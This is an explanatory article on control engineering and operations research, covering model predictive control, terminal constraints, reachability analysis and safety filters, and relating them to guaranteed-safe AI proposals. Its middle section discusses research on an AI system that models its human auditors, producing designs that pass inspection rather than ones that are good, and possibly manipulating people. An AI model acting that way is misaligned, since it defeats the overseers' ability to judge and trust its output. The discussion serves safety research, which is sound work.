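# Human-set objectives and machine optimization in control engineering and operations research

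## Who does what when a machine optimizes for people

Control engineering keeps physical systems, such as aircraft, refineries and heating systems, behaving as people want by measuring them and correcting them as they run. Operations research applies mathematics to planning problems, such as which bus serves which route, how much stock a warehouse should hold, and which crew flies which plane. In both fields, people write down a quantity to minimize or maximize and the conditions that any acceptable answer must meet. A computer then uses a mathematical description of the system to search for the best answer that meets those conditions. The computer usually has no description of the people who wrote the problem or of those who will judge the answer.

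Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, now propose to build very capable AI systems in a similar way. Whether the older practice supports these proposals depends on exactly what the people do and what the machine does. The example of a heated house shows most of this division of work.

### A house with a heat pump

In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) describe a controller that ran the heating of an occupied family house in Switzerland for several six-day stretches in the spring of 2026. A heat pump warms water that runs through pipes under the floor. The controller had to keep one storey of living space comfortable using as little heat as possible.

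The *plant* is whatever the engineer wants to control, here the living floor and its heating pipes. Its *state* is the set of numbers that sum up its condition at a given moment. Shi and Jones used the room temperature and the floor temperature. The floor temperature matters because a warm floor keeps heating the room after the pump stops. The *input* is what the controller can change, here the heating power. The weather also affects the house, but no controller can change it, so engineers call it a *disturbance*.

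The *plant model* predicts the next state from the recent states, the input and the weather. Here it is a statistical formula that Shi and Jones refitted every hour to the latest five days of measurements from the house.

The *objective* was the heat delivered over the next eight hours. The *constraint* was a temperature limit: at least 21.5 °C in dull weather, with 20.5 °C or 19.5 °C allowed as the sun grew stronger. The *solver* is the algorithm that looks for the best plan, which here meant 32 heating levels, one for each quarter of an hour. In its general form, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, the problem reads

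$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{31}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{31} \ell(x_i,u_i,w_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i,w_i), \quad T^{\text{low}}_i \le g(x_i) \le T^{\text{high}}_i$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input, $w$ the weather, $f$ the plant model and $\ell$ the energy cost of one step. The function $g$ turns the state into the temperature that counts for comfort.

The computer carries out only the first of the 32 steps. Fifteen minutes later it reads the thermometers again and solves the whole problem again. Using measurements to choose the next action in this way is called *feedback*, and it is why a rough model can be good enough. Around the fourth day of one run, an occupant opened a window and the temperature dropped. The plant model had no term for windows and didn't need one, because the next reading showed the lower temperature and the computer based its next plan on that reading.

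The household pays for electricity, but the electricity meter in this house also counted the hot water for the taps, so Shi and Jones minimized the heat going into the floor instead. That substitute is sensible and probably harmless, but people had to make that judgment. The solver would minimize heat whether or not heat tracked the bill.

Someone also has to decide how strict the comfort limit is. On a very cold morning, there may be no plan that satisfies it, which leaves the problem without a solution. Engineers therefore often allow violations but add a penalty for each degree, so the optimizer can trade some comfort for lower energy use. The designer chooses the size of the penalty. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of this choice in a simulated house in Brussels. They tested three algorithms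 at twelve penalty levels. One plans with a model, as in the Swiss house, and two learn by trial and error. At the lowest penalties, the best plan was to leave the heating off. At the highest penalty, the three algorithms' energy use was within 2% of each other. Switching from the highest penalty to a comfort requirement raised energy use by 7% for the planning algorithm and by about 30% for the learning algorithms.

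The formula that people chose therefore affected the result more than the algorithm that solved it. The test used a single building with perfect weather forecasts, and the 30% depends on a ceiling that the researchers chose for the learners' penalty. The solver worked correctly when it left the house unheated, because a cold house is the right answer to a problem that puts almost no penalty on discomfort.

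### Designers, operators and people in the plant

People have three roles in the Swiss house. *Designers* set the task. Shi and Jones chose the objective, the eight-hour horizon and the form of the plant model, but they decided which floor to heat after talking with the residents, and lowered the limit for sunny hours because of what the residents told them. *Operators* run the system from day to day and can override it. Other people are *part of the plant*. To the controller, the person who opened that window was an outside disturbance, like the weather.

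One person can hold all three roles. Shi and Jones define the "user" as "the person or team responsible for setting such operating limits", meaning a resident in a home or an operations team in a larger building. The user sets a discomfort budget before the controller starts, measured in kelvin-hours (one degree outside the range for one hour is one kelvin-hour). Setting this budget is part of the designer's job, and the user who does it may also operate the system and open windows.

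In control engineering, Samad (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, sorts such arrangements into four templates: human in the plant, human in the controller, control shared between person and machine, and loops with many agents. These labels describe where a person sits in the loop but not what the computer contains about that person, which is what matters for the safety argument.

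A *behaviour model* represents people as part of the plant. An *evaluator model* is the optimizing system's internal representation of the people who set its task or judge its output. Heating research has examples of both.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, built an office controller that forecasts occupancy together with temperature. People give off heat and need fresh air, so a controller that can anticipate a full room has an advantage over one that reacts only once the room is stuffy. In simulation, the whole system, of which the occupancy forecast is one part, used 11.2% less energy than the best competing methods and cut discomfort by 44.2%. The system models people's behaviour by predicting whether they will be in the room, but it doesn't model what they think of the controller.

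Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, added an evaluator model to much the same heating problem. Their inner controller is an ordinary one that plans the heating with fixed settings for the day. Around it runs a slower loop. Every evening the occupant says whether today was better or worse than yesterday, and an algorithm uses the answers to estimate a hidden score $J(\theta,z)$ for settings $\theta$ in outdoor temperature $z$. It assumes that the occupant prefers today with probability

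$$\sigma\big(J(\theta_t,z_t)-J(\theta_{t-1},z_{t-1})\big), \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

so a large difference in score gives a nearly certain answer and a small one gives something close to a coin toss. For the next day the algorithm picks the settings that promise the largest improvement under any score function still compatible with the answers so far. Over two simulated months this raised the occupant's score by up to 23%. The occupants were simulated too: one cared only about cost, the other only about comfort.

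This system is little cause for concern. It can adjust only two settings, a price threshold and a daytime minimum temperature, and one yes-or-no answer a day for two months carries at most about sixty bits of information about the occupant. It can increase the occupant's approval only by heating the building differently. But the outer loop optimizes for that approval, rather than for temperature and the bill as the inner controller does.

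The line between the two kinds of model is blurry in places. The comfort temperature in the Swiss house is a weighted average, 26/35 room and 9/35 floor, and Shi and Jones tuned those weights to the residents' feedback. The weights therefore contain some information about the judges, but they are two fixed numbers that anyone can read, and no search can find in them what else might please the residents. An evaluator model is worrying to the extent that it predicts the judges' reactions to things nobody wrote down.

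### The case for leaving the judges out

The proposal to build capable AI on a similar pattern is called guaranteed-safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define it by three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. In control engineering terms, the world model is a plant model and the safety specification resembles a constraint. Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design. They also expect that the world model will often have to cover human behaviour, which requires a behaviour model but does not by itself require an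 evaluator model.

The fullest argument for keeping evaluator models out comes from two AI safety researchers, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They distinguish what people want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a design that looks good after a limited inspection. A model of human approval is a model of the procedure. Problems arise when the procedure's result differs from what people want, though the two usually agree.

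In one example, engineers ask a very capable AI system to design a mass transit system for a new city. As a precaution, they first run the AI in isolation on data from an invented city, then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far engineers can trust a design that looks good to them depends on whether the system used a model of humans. If it didn't, the design probably looks good because it is good, since the search wasn't optimizing for their approval. If it did, the search may have found a design that suits the audit better than it suits the city. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exam papers. The score is still some evidence of what the student knows, but it becomes weaker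 evidence as it rises.

They make the point in words. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of its size. Let $G$ mean that the design is good and $A$ that the auditors approve it:

$$\frac{P(G\mid A)}{P(\text{not }G\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid G)}{P(A\mid \text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designs are good and that the auditors pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Their approval then raises the chance that a design is good from 50% to 90%. If the search has a model of the auditors and its bad designs pass 80% of the time instead of 10%, approval raises that chance only to 53%.

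But a system that models people may also produce more good designs to begin with. If 90% of its designs are good, approval leaves the engineers 91% confident that a design is good, slightly better off than in the first case. They would have been 90% confident without the audit, so it added only one percentage point. That is acceptable to anyone who already trusts the system, but the engineers in the example ran the audit because they weren't sure they could trust it.

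The argument depends on an assumption, which Kumar and Garrabrant state openly, that a bad design that looks good is easier to come up with than a good one. The danger exists to the extent that this is true. The assumption hardly applies to the temperature of a living room, since the residents will notice the cold, but it is easy to believe for a transit network whose faults take ten years to show. People also dislike being fooled, and a perfect model of them would include that dislike. However, relying on this means trusting the system to have learned that preference correctly, which is hard to justify while the system is under audit.

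Leaving out the human model doesn't fully remove the problem. Auditors who find a flaw send the system back for repair, and after enough rounds the version that passes may be one whose flaws they cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it the weaker pressure because it acts only when people audit and repair, whereas a system with a human model can optimize against their judgement throughout its search. They also warn that a programming error does more harm in a system full of information about human preferences (their toy case is an objective with its sign flipped), and that a good psychological model of people is most of what a system would need to manipulate them.

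Proponents of building systems without models of humans concede that it is hard to see how to get useful work out of them. Somebody must turn a vague wish into an exact task, and written objectives tend to leave out things that people care about. If the system may not fill the gaps by consulting a model of its users, people or other machines without such a model must fill them. The proponents give the example of a transit system, which exists to carry people, and doubt that anyone could even state the task without modelling humans somewhere.

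The broad term "human models" covers two kinds of model that are useful to distinguish here. A transit planner needs to know where passengers board and how long they will wait before giving up and driving. A model that predicts this is a behaviour model, and it does not directly help get a bad plan past the city council. A model that predicts how the council will react to a slide deck is an evaluator model, and the audit argument applies directly to it. The two kinds can overlap, since council members also ride buses and a sufficiently detailed model of passengers would start to predict council members. A forecast of boardings per stop is far less detailed than that.

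Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive. They wanted more practical work on safe systems without human models, and they found that nearly all the practical work in AI safety used such models, while the work that avoided them was mostly theory. They were looking at AI research, but engineers and planners have been running solvers without evaluator models for decades, in systems where mistakes lose money and sometimes kill people. What can that experience show about a proposal to build far more capable machines in the same way?

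## Model predictive control, step by step

The controller in the Swiss house planned eight hours of heating, carried out the first 15 minutes of the plan, then read the thermometers and made a new plan. Engineers call this method *model predictive control* (MPC). Oil refineries have used it since the 1970s, so there is a long record of machines searching for their next action under an objective that people wrote.

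### The loop and the problem inside it

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, describe the basic idea as forecasting a system's behaviour with a model and optimizing the forecast to find the best move to make now. If sensors can't measure the plant's full state, the computer estimates it from past measurements. The solver then looks for the sequence of inputs that minimizes the objective function over a fixed number of future steps, the *horizon*. The horizon moves forward with each step because it always ends the same number of steps ahead, so some engineers call this receding-horizon control.

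In its usual textbook form, the problem at each step is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\left(x_i^\top Q\,x_i+u_i^\top R\,u_i\right)+V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathbb{X}_f$$

where $N$ is the length of the horizon and $x_0$ is the latest measured state. Engineers measure $x$ and $u$ from a target, so zero means that the plant is where it should be. The expression inside the sum is the *stage cost*, the price of one step. $Q$ and $R$ are matrices of weights: a large $Q$ makes distance from the target expensive, and a large $R$ makes effort expensive. For a plant with one state and one input they are two ordinary numbers. The sets $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ contain the permitted states and inputs.

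The last two ingredients account for the plant's operation after step $N$, where the plan ends. The *terminal cost* $V_f$ estimates the cost after the horizon. The *terminal constraint* $x_N\in\mathbb{X}_f$ requires the plan to end in a state from which the plant can continue operating safely. The formula for the Swiss house had neither. A house that is a little too cold at the end of its eight-hour plan can warm up again, but some plants cannot recover from a bad final state.

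### A permitted move with no permitted successor

Take a plant with a single state that obeys

$$x_{\text{next}}=1.5x+u,\qquad -1\le u\le 1,\qquad |x|\le 3.$$

For example, $x$ could be the temperature of a chemical reactor relative to a reference point, and $u$ could be heating or cooling. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so with no input any deviation grows by half at every step. The heat damages the vessel when $x$ exceeds 3. The reactor produces more when it is hot, so its designers replace the usual quadratic cost with an objective that rewards high $x$.

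Suppose $x$ is 1.9 and the horizon is one step. With no input, the next state would be 2.85. The solver adds $u=0.15$ to reach exactly 3.0, the highest permitted state, which is the correct answer to the problem as written. But from 3.0, the lowest state the reactor can reach next, even with full cooling, is $1.5\times 3-1=3.5$. The solver then finds no solution, and the vessel overheats whatever the controller does.

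A longer horizon doesn't solve the problem with this objective. Let the state be $2+d$. Under full cooling the next state is $1.5(2+d)-1=2+1.5d$, so any excess over 2 grows by half at every step. With a ten-step horizon and an objective that sums $x$ over those steps, the best plan moves the state to about 2.026 and then lets the excess grow until the state reaches exactly 3 on the tenth step. After the first step of that plan, the reactor is still nine steps from its limit, but the new horizon extends one step further, and even full cooling can't keep the state within bounds on that last step.

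An objective that pushes the plant towards its limits is normal in industry. Qin and Badgwell (2003) note in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* that the most profitable operating point of a process unit often lies where several constraints meet. A useful controller therefore has to keep the plant close to its limits without crossing them.

A terminal constraint solves the reactor's problem. Suppose every plan must end in a state between −2 and 2. From 1.9, the one-step solver now picks $u=-0.85$ and lands on 2.0, where $u=-1$ holds the reactor indefinitely. The input $u=-x/2$ holds any state in that range in place, because $1.5x-0.5x=x$, and it stays within the input limits when $|x|\le 2$. Engineers call such a range *control invariant*. *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) defines a control invariant set as one in which every state has at least one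 permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. For this reactor, one line of algebra gives the limit of 2, but larger plants need the methods in the next section.

The designers give up no usable operating range, since the reactor cannot be held between 2 and 3. The 3 is the vessel's limit, which a designer can read off a data sheet. The 2 depends on how strong the cooling is relative to the reaction, so designers have to calculate it. The original constraint was correct but left out information the solver needed. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) gives a worked example of the same problem, with MATLAB code, and fixes it in the same way.

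The repair works for many plants besides this reactor. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if, whenever its optimization problem has a solution, the problem at the next step has one too. Suppose the solver has found a permitted plan that ends in the terminal set, and the computer applies the first input. The remaining inputs, followed by one that keeps the plant inside the terminal set, form a permitted plan for the next step. Such a final input exists because the set is control invariant. The new plan may be poor, but it shows that the next problem has a solution. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a controller that has a solution when it starts will always have one.

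*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this argument, above all an exact model and constraints that don't change. The reactor at 2.0 depends heavily on the exact model. Its cooling is already at full power, so even a slightly wrong coefficient matters, as a later section shows.

### Why the plant settles

A controller that always has a permitted plan can still behave badly. For example, the same plant might have the ordinary objective of returning to $x=0$, with $Q=1$, $R=3$, a one-step horizon and a penalty of $x^2$ on the final state. Near the target, where no limits come into play, the solver minimizes $3u^2+(1.5x+u)^2$. The solution is $u=-0.375x$, which makes the next state $1.125x$, so the plant moves an eighth further from its target at each step even though the solver finds the exact optimum every time.

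The horizon is too short, so the objective includes the full penalty on effort but only one step of the benefit. Looking two steps ahead changes the factor from 1.125 to 0.79, so the deviation shrinks. An infinite horizon gives 0.54. The infinite-horizon case for linear plants without constraints was part of the theory that Rudolf Kalman and others developed in the early 1960s. With a perfect model, an infinite horizon stabilizes any reasonable linear plant under almost any choice of weights.

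Constraints make an infinite horizon much harder to compute. Mayne, Rawlings, Rao and Scokaert (2000), in a survey that became the standard reference, showed how a terminal cost can stand in for the missing steps. Inside the terminal set there must be some simple control law $\kappa$ under which the terminal cost falls, at every step, by at least the stage cost $\ell$:

$$V_f(x_{\text{next}})\le V_f(x)-\ell\big(x,\kappa(x)\big)$$

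Now return to the shifted plan. Compared with the old plan, it no longer includes the cost of the step just taken. It does include one extra step at the end, but the fall in terminal cost pays for that. The solver's new plan costs no more than the shifted one. If $V(x)$ is the lowest cost from state $x$, it follows that

$$V(x_{\text{next}})\le V(x)-\ell(x,u_0).$$

The optimal cost therefore keeps falling as long as the plant is away from its target. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *Lyapunov function*. It is like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

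The reactor plant gives a numerical example, with $Q=R=1$ and a terminal set from −1 to 1. Inside that set, the law $u=-x$ halves the state at each step, with a stage cost of $2x^2$. A terminal cost of $\tfrac{8}{3}x^2$ falls by exactly $2x^2$ when $x$ halves, so the condition holds. From $x=1$ with a one-step horizon, the best permitted input is −1, which moves the state to 0.5 and gives a total plan cost of 2.667. The first step accounts for 2 of that, so the next plan's cost should be at most 0.667. The shifted plan would use $u=-0.5$ and have exactly that cost, but the solver finds $u=-0.545$, which lowers it to 0.659.

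*On the Approximation of Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2018) proves both properties for one such controller. If the first problem has a solution, so does every later one, and the plant converges to its target. These terminal conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. With an ordinary objective, a long enough horizon can also give stability, as the change from 1.125 to 0.79 suggests. Leaving out the terminal constraint simplifies the problem and can let the controller start from more states. Researchers have long argued about this. Mayne published what he called an "apologia" for terminal conditions, and *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* returned to the question in November 2026.

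### How engineers choose the weights

An engineer who watched the plant drift away under $R=3$ might try $R=1$. The next state would then be $0.75x$, and the plant would settle. The engineer would be changing $R$ because the first setting gave a bad response, not because they had discovered that effort matters only a third as much as people thought.

Qin and Badgwell outline the procedure that MPC software vendors followed around 1999. Engineers decide which variables to control and which to adjust. They then test the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days, moving each input 8 to 15 times, and fit a model to the results. They enter initial weights, simulate the controller with the model, and alter the model to see how much model error the tuning can tolerate. Next they connect the software to the plant without letting it act, to check its predictions. Finally they let it take control and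 keep adjusting the weights as needed.

The objective in these products has more parts than the textbook version. In most cases it looks roughly like this:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(\lVert y_j-y_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert_Q^2+\lVert s_j\rVert_T^2\right)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(\lVert u_j-u^{\text{target}}\rVert_R^2+\lVert \Delta u_j\rVert_S^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert e\rVert_Q^2$ means $e^\top Q e$. The four terms penalize measured outputs $y$ that leave their desired path, constraint violations of size $s$, inputs that differ from their long-run targets, and rapid changes in an input. The computer predicts the outputs over $P$ steps and plans $M$ input moves.

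The last weight, $S$, can have little to do with what anyone values. Engineers may set it high even in a plant where nobody minds how often a valve moves, because a large $S$ makes the controller gentler and so less sensitive to errors in the model. It also fixes a numerical problem. The temperatures on neighbouring trays of a distillation column respond to the inputs in almost the same way, so moving them independently takes huge swings in the inputs, which a larger $S$ reduces.

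With hundreds of variables, finding a consistent set of weights becomes hard. Qin and Badgwell quote two engineers, Prett and García, who complained that combining many objectives into one does not let a designer "reflect the true performance requirements".

In 1964, Kalman asked the reverse question of which objectives a given controller is optimal for. For linear plants with one input, he showed that a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its *return difference* has a size of at least one at every frequency. To find the return difference, engineers imagine cutting the loop, sending a signal in at one side of the cut, and subtracting what comes back at the other. A size of at least one means that feedback never makes the system more sensitive to variations in its components. A designer could satisfy this condition, and so build an optimal controller, without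 having any objective in mind.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that the condition disappears if the objective may also contain products of state and input. Every linear feedback law without memory is then optimal for some quadratic objective, but this can mean little. As a trivial example, the controller $u=-kx$ minimizes $(u+kx)^2$ for any $k$, because it makes that expression zero. With $k=0.1$, the controller is optimal for that objective even though the distance of the plant above from its target grows by 40% a step.

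So nobody can tell what the designers cared about just by looking at a well-behaved controller's weights. Weights fitted to people's recorded preferences are an exception, which a later section covers. Qin and Badgwell describe a refinery hierarchy in which one optimizer seeks the most profitable settings for the whole plant about once a day, and others refine them for each unit about once an hour. The MPC controller moves the plant towards those settings minute by minute, and simple loops adjust the valves every second. The clearest statements of value are in the upper levels, where the economics come in, and in the constraints. Anyone who wants to use MPC as a precedent for writing human values into a machine should look there, since the controller's weights are largely chosen to make the loop behave well.

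### Constraints that can give way

A valve can't open further than fully open, so limits on inputs are usually *hard*, meaning that every plan the solver produces must satisfy them. If limits on outputs such as temperature are also hard, a large disturbance, like a very cold morning for a heated house, can leave the solver with no solution. Hard output limits can also destabilize some plants, particularly those that first respond to an input by moving in the wrong direction.

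Most MPC products therefore use *soft* output limits, which work like the discomfort penalty in the simulated Brussels house. The constraint $y\le y_{\max}$ becomes $y\le y_{\max}+s$, where $s$ is zero or more, and the objective penalizes $s$. Suppose the reactor has reached 3.0 and its limit is soft. The solver now returns $u=-1$ with a violation of 0.5, and full cooling is the best available action. The soft limit lets the solver return an answer, but it doesn't make the cooling any stronger, so the reactor still goes to 3.5, then 4.25, then 5.375.

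The solver may also cross a soft limit when it doesn't have to. In the first version of the example, with no terminal constraint, suppose the objective adds one point per unit of $x$ and subtracts $10s^2$ for a violation. From 1.9, the solver picks $u=0.20$ and reaches 3.05, because a quadratic penalty is almost zero for a small violation. If the penalty is proportional to $s$ instead, at any rate above one point per unit, the solver stays at 3.0 whenever it can. Mathematicians call this an *exact penalty*. At least one product in Qin and Badgwell's survey, Aspen Target, used it.

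When soft limits conflict, the solver spreads the violation among them according to their weights. Qin and Badgwell find this unsatisfactory because some limits matter much more than others. In the 1980s, engineers at several companies began ranking constraints instead. Some of the products that followed drop the lowest-ranked constraints when the controller cannot satisfy every constraint. Another, DMC-plus, sets its long-run targets by solving a series of smaller problems. It finds the best result for the top-ranked outputs, holds that result fixed, and then does the best it can for the next group.

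The same idea helps when equipment fails. Grosdidier, Froisy and Hammann (1988) simulated a refinery unit that burns deposits off used catalyst. After an oxygen sensor failed, the controller had only two temperatures left to control, and both responded to its adjustments in nearly the same way. Using a priority engineers had set in advance, it controlled the flue gas temperature and left the other uncontrolled. When that function was switched off, the same failure led to erratic adjustments.

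A ranking is much easier to discuss than a matrix of weights. A plant manager can say that one temperature matters more than another, and an engineer can check whether the controller behaves accordingly. A strict ranking has its own drawback, though, because the controller will give up any amount of the second goal for the smallest improvement in the first. People, including operators, also revise the limits while the controller is running.

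### From refineries to other industries

The idea of solving, acting and solving again is older than its industrial use. Qin and Badgwell trace it to a 1963 paper by Propoi and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus, which describes the loop almost exactly as engineers run it today. In 1976 Jacques Richalet and colleagues gave the first account of such controllers in industrial use, on a refinery distillation column, a steam generator in a power station and a PVC plant. They reported gains of $150,000 a year from the refinery column and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns in the PVC plant.

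Engineers at Shell had independently developed a version and first used it in 1973. Charles Cutler and B. L. Ramaker presented it in 1979. It handled constraints in a makeshift way until 1983, when Shell engineers described a version that included them directly in the optimization problem.

Richalet and colleagues also explained that the profit came from running closer to the constraint, since holding a temperature steady earns little by itself. If a temperature swings ten degrees above and below its average, operators have to keep the average ten degrees below the limit. A controller that halves the swing lets them run five degrees closer. Running closer to the limit also leaves the controller less room for error.

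By 1999, the companies that sold MPC reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as about five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of those that Qin and Badgwell could assign to an industry. The largest single controller used 283 inputs to control 603 outputs. These figures are rough because each company decided what counted as one application. A single application might be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller with thousands of copies on the road. The total also left out controllers that operating companies built for themselves.

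*Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a later survey that asked for opinions instead of counting installations. In March 2018, 66 members of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control rated the practical impact of various control methods. For MPC, 62% said the impact was already high and 85% expected high future impact. For PID control, the simple method that reacts to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, the figures were 91% and 78%. The share who rated MPC's current impact as high was similar among respondents with backgrounds in process industries (59%), aerospace (64%) and cars (60%), though only ten were from the car industry.

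These were the views of committee members with an interest in control, so they are better evidence of MPC's reputation than of how many plants use it. Samad and colleagues point out that commercial aircraft still fly with PID loops, partly because certifying anything new takes so long. Badgwell and Qin, in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, still describe refining and chemicals as the areas where MPC is most accepted. Schofield (2025) reports in *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN* that classical controllers still dominate the technical infrastructure at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

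In the same survey, only 26% of respondents rated the current impact of robust control as high. Robust control seeks guarantees that hold when the model is wrong, so this result bears on how far the record supports proofs of safety. MPC, which came out of industry rather than theory, scored much higher. Its early success also owed little to the proofs described above. Qin and Badgwell found that none of the products on sale made full use of the stability results, and that practitioners did not regard stability as a serious problem. Engineers relied mostly on simulation, although they could not simulate every combination of constraints the plant might encounter.

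These controllers probably worked without mathematical guarantees partly because many of the plants settled down by themselves. The first MPC algorithms predicted a plant's future from its measured response to past inputs, and they cut that response off once the effect had died away. This method only works for plants that settle by themselves, which the reactor in the example does not. DMC-plus also had a safeguard similar to a terminal constraint. It put a heavy weight on the last planned input and switched itself off if the plan ended too far from its target. The thousands of applications in the 1999 survey are therefore good evidence for feedback, careful testing and a willingness to shut the controller down, but much weaker evidence for mathematical guarantees.

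## Controllers built to satisfy a safety specification

Few plants are as simple as the reactor in the previous section, where one line of algebra gave the safe limit of 2. More general methods start from a *specification*, a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable, and produce a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. The reactor's specification is that the state must always stay between −3 and 3.

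### Working backwards from the limit

The *safe set* contains the states from which some controller can keep the plant within its limits forever. *Reachability analysis* finds it by starting at the limits and working backwards. The reactor obeys $x_{\text{next}}=1.5x+u$, with $u$ between −1 and 1. If the state is to be at most 3 after one step, it can be at most $(3+1)/1.5=2.67$ now, because full cooling takes 2.67 to exactly 3. If it is to stay within the limit for two steps, it must be at most 2.67 after the first, so it can be at most 2.44 now. Repeating the calculation gives

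$$L_{k+1}=\frac{L_k+1}{1.5}:\qquad 3,\;\; 2.67,\;\; 2.44,\;\; 2.30,\;\; 2.20,\;\; 2.13,\;\dots\;\to\; 2$$

From 2.30, for example, full cooling leads to 2.44, 2.67 and 3.00, and the next step exceeds the limit. The gap between $L_k$ and 2 shrinks by a third each round, so after twelve rounds it is below 0.01. The same calculation with the signs reversed gives a lower limit of −2.

The sequence never reaches 2, so every number in it is slightly too high. A computer that stopped at 2.01 would count that state as safe, although full cooling would keep the reactor within its limit for only eleven more steps. Engineers can avoid this error by starting from a small range known to be safe, such as −1 to 1, and enlarging it with the same formula. The upper limits are then 1.33, 1.56, 1.70 and so on. Each of these ranges is control invariant, because full cooling takes its hottest state into the smaller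 range before it. The computer can therefore stop after any round and have a safe range, though not the largest one possible.

For other plants, engineers describe the limits with a function $h(x)$, the margin that remains before the plant breaks one. It is $3-|x|$ for the reactor, and negative values mean failure. The *value* $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the plant will ever have if it starts at $x$ and the controller does as well as possible. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation that this value satisfies:

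$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_{u}V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

The value $V$ of a state is the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on if it always uses the best available input. It equals the present margin or the value of the next state under the best input, whichever is smaller. The safe set consists of the states where $V$ is at least zero. This relation also supplies the controller, since in any safe state the input that maximizes the next state's value leads to another safe state.

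Real plants also face disturbances. As *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) explains, reachability analysis usually treats them as an opponent in a game who always pushes the plant towards failure. Suppose stray heat can raise or lower the reactor's state by up to 0.1 per step. The formula becomes $(L+1-0.1)/1.5$, and the safe limit falls from 2 to 1.8. The proof then covers any pattern of disturbances up to 0.1 per step, but does not cover larger ones.

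The reactor's safe set is a pair of numbers. With more state variables it can have almost any shape, so the standard solvers lay a grid over the states and store a value of $V$ at every point, which they update in every round. With 100 points per dimension, the two temperatures of the Swiss house need 10,000 points. The simple car used as the worked example in the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) has two position coordinates and a heading, so it needs a million. Six variables need a trillion, and the twelve that describe the position, orientation and motion of a rigid aircraft need $10^{24}$. The tutorial concludes that using the method directly is intractable for most systems.

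Researchers have therefore begun to replace the grid with neural networks. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* cites a 2024 method tested with up to 16 state variables. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 state variables. A network fitted to $V$ is an approximation without a proof, which a later section discusses.

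### Control barrier functions and safety filters

If an engineer can guess a safe set, checking the guess may take much less work than computing the set from nothing. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe such a check for plants that change continuously, with $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state. The designer proposes a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the supposed safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It is a *control barrier function* if in every state some permitted input satisfies

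$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far from the boundary, $h$ may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

In the 1940s Nagumo proved that the condition on the boundary is necessary and sufficient for a system to stay inside the set. Some later methods extended the condition to the interior by forbidding $h$ to fall anywhere. This is far too strict, because a car 100 metres from a wall could never drive any closer. The term $-\alpha(h)$ removes that restriction. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the plant in the set, and brings it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. They also prove a converse for bounded sets, which is that if some controller can keep the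 plant inside, then $h$ passes the test.

A continuous version of the reactor obeys $\dot x=0.5x+u$. Its safe limit is again 2, where full cooling balances the heat of the reaction. With $h=2-x$ and $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition becomes $u\le 2-1.5x$.

Now suppose that another controller runs the reactor for production and proposes an input $k(x)$. A *safety filter* sits between that controller and the plant and solves a small problem at each moment:

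$$\min_{u}\;\tfrac12\lVert u-k(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

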